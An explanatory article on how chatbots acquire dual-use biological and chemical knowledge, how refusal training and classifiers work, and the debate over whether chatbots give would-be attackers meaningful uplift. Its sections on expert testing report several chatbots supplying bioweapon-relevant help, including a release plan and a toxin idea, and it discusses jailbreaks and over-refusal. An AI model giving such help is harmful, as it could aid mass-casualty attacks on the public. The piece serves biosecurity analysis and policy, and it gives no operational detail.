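# Safeguards against chatbots giving out dangerous technical knowledge, and the national-security case about them

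## How chatbots come to hold dangerous knowledge and how they are taught to refuse

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, including biology, chemistry and physics. Some of what they can explain is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work, such as vaccine research, and the making of weapons. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cause the most concern, and officials group them as CBRN because they can cause mass casualties. Developers train their models to decline requests for help with such weapons. Several also add safeguards around the model, including classifiers (separate models that block dangerous-looking requests and answers), account bans, and fuller access for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much danger chatbots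 add and how well the safeguards work.

### How the knowledge gets in

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to calculate which word is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Developers set these numbers through pre-training. They have the model guess each next word (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word) in an immense quantity of text from websites, books and journals, and adjust the weights slightly after each guess to make the right word more likely. A model guesses the next word of a microbiology textbook better if its weights encode some microbiology, so pre-training teaches it a good deal of science as well as grammar, without anyone entering facts one by one.

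*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes factual knowledge as spread across a model's billions of parameters and entangled with the patterns of language, which makes any single fact hard to inspect or change. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how models come to recall and recognise facts, cites work that places factual associations in one type of layer. Those layers still contain an enormous number of weights, and a developer cannot simply delete the information about a particular pathogen.

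*LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, found that models recall a fact better when its subject and answer often appear together in that text. But the model also learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training, forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times, and kept learning and forgetting facts as training continued. A detail from a handful of specialist papers is therefore less likely to end up in a model than a common textbook fact, but developers can't count on rarity to keep it out.

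### From scattered facts to an explanation

A model can also combine facts learned from separate places. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives a simple example. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin. The researchers found an internal pattern for "Dallas is in Texas" connecting to another for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is persuasive evidence because a purely memorised answer would not depend on the middle step. The fuller technical account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the two-step route runs alongside a memorised shortcut, and that the method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.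 Models can combine facts this way, but it is much less clear how often they do.

An older experiment, described in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), went further. Researchers trained a model only on the distances between one unnamed city and other, named ones. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions that depended on knowing this, although no document in that training set gave the answer. The researchers were concerned that a developer might remove a dangerous fact from the training text but leave enough hints for the model to reconstruct it. Working out a city from distances is much simpler than working out a laboratory method, so the experiment shows that such reconstruction is possible but gives little evidence of how much a model could reconstruct.

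A search engine indexes pages that other people wrote and returns a ranked list of them. The user has to know the right terms, open the pages, decide which to trust and fill in whatever the writers took for granted. A chatbot instead writes a new text to answer the question. It can put specialist vocabulary into plain words and, if the user doesn't understand, try again at a simpler level. It can also make false statements as confidently as true ones, and a beginner will have trouble spotting them.

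Chatbots now search the web and search engines show AI summaries above their links, so the boundary between the two has blurred. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to keep a comparison group away from Google's AI Overview so that its members would have the internet but no AI.

### Uplift, novices and the prominence of biology

Such comparisons are meant to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. If the person would have done just as well by searching, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answer looks alarming.

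Much of the concern is about uplift to novices, people with little or no training in the relevant technical field. A novice in this literature may still be very able. Zhang and colleagues counted as a novice anyone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and their participants ranged from people with backgrounds in English and philosophy to science and engineering students who could program.

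Most of the public evidence concerns biology, partly because an infectious agent can spread far beyond where it is released, while a chemical or an explosive does most of its damage nearby. Biology is also unusually open. Medical research appears in public journals, so it ends up in training data, and outside researchers can write test questions about it without a security clearance. They generally use harmless stand-ins, because working with the dangerous knowledge itself could break the law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and could produce results that should not be published. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for instance, used a public multiple-choice test whose questions cover related but harmless biology.

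Findings about biological weapons don't automatically apply to other weapons. Chemical weapons depend heavily on controlled materials and on handling them safely in quantity, and developers' published tests have given them less attention. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which is scarce and closely guarded by governments. Governments also keep much of the design knowledge secret, so a proper test of a chatbot would have to compare its answers with classified information, and the public probably wouldn't see the result. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, requires a radioactive source. Conventional explosives fall outside CBRN in the strict sense. Information about them and attacks using them are far more common, but a single attack usually kills far fewer people than would die in the scenarios that dominate the debate about biology.

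### Refusal training, step by step

Pre-training produces a "base" model, which continues whatever text someone gives it. Developers then turn this model into a helpful chatbot through post-training, which includes refusal training.

Developers start by collecting requests. Some are plainly harmful, some are plainly innocent, and a fair share are borderline, because a model trained only on blatant cases might learn to refuse based on alarming words alone. For each request, people (or another model that follows written rules) supply the answer the developer wants. For a harmful request, this is usually a brief refusal, perhaps with an offer of safer help. The developer then trains the model to imitate these answers, adjusting its weights much as in pre-training but with far less text.

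Next, the model writes several answers to the same request and raters mark the better ones. The developer uses those judgements in reinforcement learning, which shifts the model's weights towards the kind of answer that scores well. Refusing to help build a weapon scores well, while refusing to help with biology homework scores badly. Testers then look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Developers add the ones they find to the next batch of training examples, each paired with the preferred answer.

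This training produces a tendency to decline that is strongest for requests resembling the training examples and less dependable for unfamiliar ones. Lindsey and colleagues looked for traces of this tendency inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features (internal patterns that often correspond to a concept) for particular harms, active mostly on the kind of text used in pre-training. These fed into broader features that respond to many sorts of harmful request in a conversation. When the researchers built their analysis from pre-training text alone, they found very few refusal features. They hypothesize that pre-training teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) then combines these into a general "harmful request" signal, which triggers the refusal.

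Awkwardly, a model can need dangerous knowledge to refuse a harmful request. In one example, the model will write an advertisement for either of two household cleaning products but declines to write one that recommends using them together. It has grounds to refuse only because it has learned that the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Refusal training thus changes a model's answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. *The Future of Facts* reviews research that supports this, finding that fine-tuning teaches a model new facts slowly and may mainly teach it to draw on what it learned in pre-training.

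An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also offers direct but preliminary evidence from inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions it was given, each with two possible answers. When researchers put a statement of harmful intent in front of each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of chance. But in roughly 93% of cases, the internal feature that marks a correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The base model still answered every question correctly with the same statements in front, so the withholding appeared only after later training. The experiment used one small model and a very simple kind of question, but the result would be hard to explain if the model had lost the knowledge.

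A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to make models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, contrasts filtering, which removes the relevant text before pre-training, with "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed the pre-training documents that contained several terms from a biological blocklist, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did badly on the stand-in questions and showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the material through as many as 10,000 steps of retraining on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best earlier methods withstood.

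So leaving dangerous text out of the training data keeps a model from learning what it contains, at least in models that are small by current standards. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can still use the same information when a search tool supplies it, so a chatbot with web access can get back some of what its maker left out.

### One question, several askers

A pupil working on a school project might ask a chatbot, in general terms, how diseases spread in crowds. A health official planning a music festival might ask the same question in the same words, and so might someone who hopes to harm the people at the festival. The model often receives only the question and any earlier messages in the conversation.

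This case is easy because any school textbook explains the role of close contact, stale air and unwashed hands. Refusing to answer would fail the pupil and the official without denying the attacker anything. Follow-up questions are harder. The pupil soon has enough, but the official may have good professional reasons to ask for details that an attacker would also want. Asking users about their purpose is of limited help, because anyone can claim to be a nurse.

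Wherever developers draw the line, some answers will reach the wrong person, and the model will refuse some legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. Classifiers have the same problem. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic is still working to reduce false alarms from the filters on its Fable model.

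### Where opinions divide

People who agree on all of this still reach different conclusions. Some argue that anyone patient enough to keep asking a chatbot can now get expertise that used to take years of training. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes roughly this argument and treats lower informational barriers as the most immediate misuse risk. Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. A weapon takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down), and they say a chatbot supplies too little of these to matter. The Belfer Center grants that physical bottlenecks "still matter" but judges that they are weakening. Developers argue that even if a model could help an attacker, refusals and the other layers of protection contain the risk.

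Experiments can show whether a chatbot helps a beginner more than an internet search does, whether refusals and filters hold against a determined user, and how well a filter can tell weapons work from ordinary research. People who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether the danger is a matter of national security and who should decide whether the safeguards are good enough, because these questions are partly political.

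## The case that chatbots put dangerous expertise within reach

People who believe chatbots have raised the risk of a mass-casualty attack usually start with the attackers. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many people who would like to kill on a large scale lack the skill to do it.
2. A chatbot can supply a good part of that skill. It gathers scattered knowledge, fits it to the user's level, answers follow-up questions and helps with planning.
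3. So more people could make a serious attempt.
4. A successful attack could do such enormous harm that even a small rise in its probability matters.

The case holds only if a lack of expertise is keeping some people from carrying out attacks, and a chatbot's help can take them far enough to be dangerous. It does not require attacks to become likely or a chatbot to do all the work.

### Motive and ability

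Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the same person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the discipline and the training. Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give the loner an expert's abilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with a similar argument that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap, and that AI could give the second group the knowledge it lacks. No one knows how many people belong to either group.

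There are exceptions. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Neither used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one. That may be right, but perhaps they also didn't want one. Lack of skill is a less obvious explanation for Ivins, who worked with dangerous microbes for a living.

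Amodei regards doubt about whether people would want to use such weapons as the best objection to the argument. A contagious weapon may infect the person who releases it. It is hard to aim, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and could take months of patient work even with an AI model's help. But Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because organised terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers do have patience, and even a rare motive only has to arise once. This reply is stronger for organised groups than for the loners with whom the argument began.

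### What a chatbot adds

Amodei writes that sceptics in 2023 said everything a chatbot could tell someone about biological weapons was already on Google. He answers that this was never true, because certain key steps and a huge amount of practical know-how were missing. His main worry is that a chatbot could guide someone through a long process over weeks or months, more than that it could reveal any particular fact. He compares this to technical support, where a person who knows little about computers can fix a complicated fault if someone patient stays on the line, hears what went wrong and suggests what to try next.

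A chatbot can also raise points that the user didn't know to ask about, which a search engine seldom does. A possible example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the agent the cult had chosen. If so, a competent biologist would have caught the mistake quickly, and a chatbot can now do the same.

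*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, gives several reasons to worry about such knowledge even though, as sceptics point out, an attacker still needs materials and equipment. Automated laboratories, outsourcing and amateur biology may make the physical obstacles easier to overcome. Some kinds of knowledge also help a person get round those obstacles, and someone who overcomes them will do more damage if they know about more dangerous agents. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) reports that companies already sell synthetic genetic material online, private laboratories take on outsourced work, and a chatbot can help manage the logistics.

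Chatbots are also beginning to use specialised software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions) on choosing and operating programs made for biologists. The agents managed the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise people need to use such programs. Whether the agents could design anything dangerous is a separate question, which the researchers recommend testing directly.

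### Why a small rise in probability would matter

The last step of the argument is to multiply the probability of an attack by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a successful attack would kill a million people. If the chance of one in a given year rises from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the expected toll rises by a thousand deaths a year, even though nearly every year would pass without one. People can therefore accept that a catastrophe is unlikely, as most experts do according to The New York Times, and still want strong precautions. The newspaper counts only a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small.

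The result of the same calculation depends heavily on the starting probability. If the yearly chance doubles from one in a million to two in a million, the expected toll rises by only one death. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That may be alarming, but converting this ratio into expected deaths requires knowing how many people try and how often they succeed without AI, and those numbers are very uncertain. Amodei would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes widely possible. He is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

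### What Relman and Esvelt saw

Most of the public testimony comes from The New York Times, which obtained more than a dozen chatbot conversations from experts, some of whom AI companies had enlisted to test their products.

In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker. By Relman's account, the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment, then laid out a plan for releasing it in public that would cause many casualties and reduce the chance of getting caught. Relman, who said the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", was disturbed enough to go out for a walk. The company later added some safeguards, but Relman thought they were insufficient.

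This unprompted help fits the argument, and Relman is well placed to recognise it. But Relman can't name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement, and asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but outsiders have to take the plan's quality on trust and can't tell whether the version the company later released would have given the same answers.

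In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death and, The New York Times reports, received accurate instructions that included what to buy. He put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was evidently Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him arriving with a dozen tubes in a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube.

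The demonstration made a strong impression. It shows that a chatbot available in 2023 could produce a plan that an expert judged accurate, and that the expert could obtain the parts. Nobody assembled them, which many sceptics think is the difficult step. Esvelt also knew enough to recognise a wrong answer, which a novice might have followed.

Esvelt has continued to question leading chatbots, and passed later transcripts to The New York Times. In one, ChatGPT warned that help with modelling how airborne particles would spread over a city was too easy to misuse, then provided it. In others, Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock by the economic damage they could do, and Claude proposed a new toxin for use on rodents, which Esvelt said a biologist could fairly easily adapt to people. A Google research tool gave another scientist, who asked not to be named, 8,000 words of instructions for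 making a virus that once caused a pandemic. The scientist found errors in them but thought they could still considerably help someone with bad intentions.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus at all and compared the job to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. But he too was concerned about experienced people using AI.

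There is at least one suspected case of someone seeking a chatbot's help with an attack. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician accused of trying to extract a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told The New York Times that the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, based on public reports, the information was already available online. The case is some evidence that would-be attackers will turn to chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots helped this suspect more than ordinary searches would have.

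### The companies' reply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told The New York Times that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT's modelling of airborne particles. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini conversations and found the information publicly available and harmless. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the virus instructions.

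Sanderford's point is fair. An expert who reads a fluent answer may fill in its gaps without noticing. Google's argument that the information is publicly available is weaker, since people who worry about chatbots already grant that much of it is public. They object that the chatbot finds, sorts and explains it. Google also presumably saw some risk in the virus instructions if it now wants its models to withhold them.

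Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because publishing the transcripts in full would spread any dangerous information they contain. The companies have an interest in playing the transcripts down. The newspaper is suing one of them, OpenAI, for copyright infringement, which it discloses in the article.

### Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that safety assessments give a false sense of security. They say the assessments use poor benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and rely too heavily on the idea that an attacker's main difficulty is tacit knowledge, which written instructions do little to provide.

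*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, explains how Brent and McKelvey's argument works. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate. Once someone has put a piece of it into words, it is no longer tacit. They then break the supposed barrier down into "elements of success", which are separate capabilities such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a model could explain each one.

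Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training, but he learned from online sources, carried out difficult chemical work and built a working bomb. His notes describe choosing between methods, dealing with practical constraints and repeatedly fixing problems, all of which require the kind of judgement that supposedly comes only from an apprenticeship. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was easily more complex than the lab work involved in handling animal viruses.

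Brent and McKelvey also held long conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Developers have since released much more capable models. In the paper's June 2025 version, Brent and McKelvey called for better benchmarks but acknowledged that it might already be too late for them to make a difference.

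The Breivik case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself dangerous technical work, which weakens the tacit-knowledge defence that lack of training is a reliable barrier. But Breivik did it without a chatbot, and if the ordinary internet was enough in 2011, his case does not show that AI adds anything. It is also a single success, and a history of lone attackers would have to include those who failed, most of whom leave no manual behind. Extending the case from explosives to viruses depends on a comparison of complexity that a virologist such as Palacios might well dispute.

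The conversations with the models are also limited as evidence, because a reader can check that the instructions are accurate but not that a beginner could follow them in a laboratory. Controlled studies of uplift are designed to test that.

Writing for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more moderate version of the case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They treat tacit knowledge as a spectrum. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks alone, and can learn to run a procedure in order and spot common failures within weeks to months. They put learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure at years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route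 to misuse doesn't require it.

The argument depends mostly on that claim, and Jia and colleagues, for good reason, don't describe the route publicly. To support the easier part, that ordinary laboratory skills are common, they cite about 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and some 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. Most of those people had teachers and a proper laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence of what a loner working in secret could do, but they suggest that many people are already past the novice stage.

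### Who is giving the warning

Amodei writes that "biology is by far the area I'm most worried about", because a biological attack could be very destructive and is very hard to defend against. He writes that models are probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

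Amodei knows more than most people about what these models can do, but he also runs Anthropic, which sells them. Warning that a product may be powerful enough to help make a plague also advertises its power. Rules could benefit Anthropic too, since it already pays for safeguards that some competitors lack, and Amodei worries in the essay that rivals could cut costs by dropping theirs. Quartz described the warning as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital". In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the industry's more sweeping predictions of doom were a ploy to raise valuations before a stock-market listing, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

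But calling its product dangerous can also hurt a company, because it invites regulation and lawsuits and frightens off some customers. People with no AI product to sell share the concern. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). Relman and Esvelt are academics, although both have worked for AI companies as testers or consultants.

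### Novices and trained people

People in this debate often conflate two claims, though either could be true without the other. One is that chatbots let novices do what only experts could do before. The other is that chatbots make people who already have training faster, more ambitious or better at the parts they don't know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as an open question which effect is the main one.

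The testimony supports the claim that chatbots help trained people much better than the claim that they help untrained people. Every tester who raised the alarm in the newspaper report was a scientist. Kuhn and Palacios both saw the danger in skilled users, and the suspect in Gujarat was a physician. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases that Anthropic found among its own users, all involving scientists. A trained person needs less help, can spot some of a chatbot's mistakes, and may lack only one piece of knowledge, such as how to turn a microbe into a weapon.

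Yet the evidence is strongest for trained people, who by Amodei's reasoning are the least likely to want to attack. His essay does say that experts might cause greater destruction with AI's help, but he mainly fears loners, and so far none of these accounts records a loner succeeding. Novices and experts also call for different precautions, since a refusal that leaves a novice with nothing may barely slow down a virologist.

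## The case that information is not what stops an attacker

Sceptics doubt that the alarming answers Relman and Esvelt received would bring anyone much closer to an attack. They argue that a chatbot mostly repeats what libraries and search engines already offer. A weapon also takes hands-on skill, equipment, materials and people who can work together in secret, none of which a chatbot's answers provide. Governments have had trouble making biological weapons even with money, laboratories and trained staff.

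### Already in the library

People who say the information is already public are arguing that a chatbot gives little uplift. On this view, a patient reader could put the same answer together from textbooks and journals, so the chatbot only saves time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) reviews the published evidence on how large the uplift is.

The reviewers found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. In the earliest, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots in a planning exercise, and the researchers concluded that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how far the students would have got with a search engine. RAND later compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had a model. That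 study had 45 participants, and the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI made a similar comparison with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish enough detail to show whether the result was significant.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the research was immature, often speculative and not open enough about its methods, and did not support popular fears about the models of the time. They reached a similar view of the specialised AI tools that biologists use to predict or design proteins, which they judged unreliable and hard to use without expertise. Four of the thirteen reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which make language models and would have to follow any rules about them. The other nine worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace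 Institute, an independent research body.

A finding of no significant uplift doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because a study with so few participants can easily miss one. The studies also stopped at written plans, so they can't show whether a better plan would have led to a weapon.

The evidence is also old. The studies that named their models covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard, FreedomGPT and Claude 3, which newer models have long since surpassed. The assessments cited in the review changed even in the six months between its two versions. In the first, Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's assessment that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". In the second, they replaced that passage with newer assessments. OpenAI had found that its deep research tool could help experts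 plan how to reproduce a known threat, as it had already found for o1, and Anthropic had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or beat people on several biology tests. The reviewers kept their conclusion, partly because Anthropic cautioned that such scores might not carry over to the real world.

The final version also mentions a new test of virology troubleshooting as a possible way to study the problem. ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on that test, The New York Times reports. Researchers have also begun to observe novices working in a real laboratory. Peppin and colleagues did not claim that their review proves today's chatbots are harmless. They wrote that it "would be irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biological risk, which they called "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

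### Skill that instructions leave out

The argument from tacit knowledge would hold even if a chatbot answered every question correctly. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* traces the idea in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that science advances through learned practices and unspoken standards as well as explicit methods. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it is elastic, but someone who has never felt elastic dough won't know when to stop. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* makes the same point about delicate laboratory work, which people learn from mentors because it relies on trained muscles and senses.

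Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks the debate about AI uses too narrow an idea of this knowledge. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes personal skill that scientists may not know they have, and that colleagues can pick up only by working beside them for a long time. Teams also build up shared knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. Other know-how is part of an organisation's habits and the way it arranges work. No single person has all of this, so a lone attacker starts with a serious handicap.

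Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, then sent extensive instructions and samples of the microbe to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't produce the weapon, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, the skills of its staff and local conditions. The plant took five years to achieve production, and its weapon differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox programme also needed its designers on site.

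The Stepnogorsk staff had about the best written help anyone could hope for, and it wasn't enough. But the Soviet Union eventually got its weapon, and it wanted production on an industrial scale. A terrorist might settle for far less, especially with an agent that spreads from person to person. Both Soviet programmes also predate much of modern biotechnology.

In a 2013 book, Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of weapons intelligence, examined the Soviet anthrax programme, two experiments in synthetic genomics and the mobile weapons laboratories that US intelligence wrongly attributed to Iraq. According to Patel (2013), who reported on a talk about the book, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge, the kind people can write down, and forget tacit knowledge. She later accepted in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but judged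 that the possibility "remains distant".

### Many stages, and the need to hide

Someone who has made or obtained a dangerous microbe must still produce enough of it, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it before they have a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that each stage takes different skills and that contamination can ruin the work at any of them. Both the American and Soviet programmes at times ran into contamination problems they could not overcome.

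Secrecy makes all this harder. A covert group usually starts with little relevant expertise, and the precautions it takes to stay hidden prevent its members from learning from each other. The prospect of a visit from inspectors or police can also lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents and some of its stock. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as evidence of this.

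Aum Shinrikyo had followers, funds and a lead scientist with graduate training in biology, but its biological weapons effort still failed. The failure may well have had several causes, though people who use the case to argue about AI often pick just one. If the scientist misunderstood the agent, a chatbot might have corrected the mistake, but it could not have kept the police away or turned a secretive cult into a good research organisation.

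Sceptics disagree about how far the argument extends to trained people. Gustavo Palacios, the virologist who compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch, was talking about do-it-yourself amateurs and made an exception for experienced actors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful about trained people. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarises, she argues that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not easily turn into skill with weapons, and that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. She accepts that experts can interpret a model's answers better than novices, though experts still have to check those answers in the laboratory.

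Palacios's exception seems hard to avoid, because a virologist already has much of the tacit skill that novices lack. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that such work requires. They use the figure to show how high the barrier is, but 30,000 is a lot of people if some of them lack only information.

### What an adviser adds

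Public information can still be hard to use. Tax law is public, but many taxpayers pay an accountant to find the rules that apply to them, judge which ones matter and explain what to do. Information about weapons may likewise be public but scattered, contradictory or unintelligible to a beginner.

A chatbot can do a similar job. It can also keep track of a conversation across sessions, as GNET notes in a piece on extremists' use of technology. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes exercises in which models gave no detailed instructions for making a weapon but offered guidance on choosing an agent, delivering it and planning the operation. It suggests that AI may not transform the risk but could still gradually weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated. So a chatbot may make a difference even when the information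 is already public.

Troubleshooting is a harder problem for the sceptics. The visiting scientists at Stepnogorsk presumably helped because they could see what was going wrong and suggest changes, and a chatbot can do some of this from a user's description. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a novice can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong, that recent experiments have found critical errors in such advice, and that even perfect advice is only words, so it can't give the user manual skill or the judgement to adapt a method to a particular laboratory.

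Her point about errors loses force as models improve. A failed experiment also shows a novice that something went wrong, although it may not show what. Her point about words is stronger, but people do acquire manual skill through practice, and an adviser who explains each failure could shorten the process. Brent and McKelvey count anything a model can articulate as no longer tacit, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that much tacit knowledge can never be put into words. They could both be right about what can be put into words and still not know how much a chatbot would shorten a beginner's practice, or whether the beginner would succeed.

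### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

If materials and skill are the real obstacles, guarding them makes sense. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours stronger export controls, which force a secret weapons programme to assemble equipment from different suppliers that may not work together. She also wants on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, because even the threat of an inspection can set a programme back.

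The measure with the widest support is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which saves them months on work such as vaccine development. Scientists have known for more than two decades that some viruses can also be rebuilt from such DNA. Before shipping an order, companies that screen check that the customer is legitimate and compare the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous microbes or toxins. They can also keep records that help investigators trace an order that got through.

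Screening appeals to sceptics for several reasons. It works the same way whether the buyer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a model on their own computer. It doesn't require software to guess a person's intentions from a question. Students remain free to ask about disease, and most customers would hardly notice the screening.

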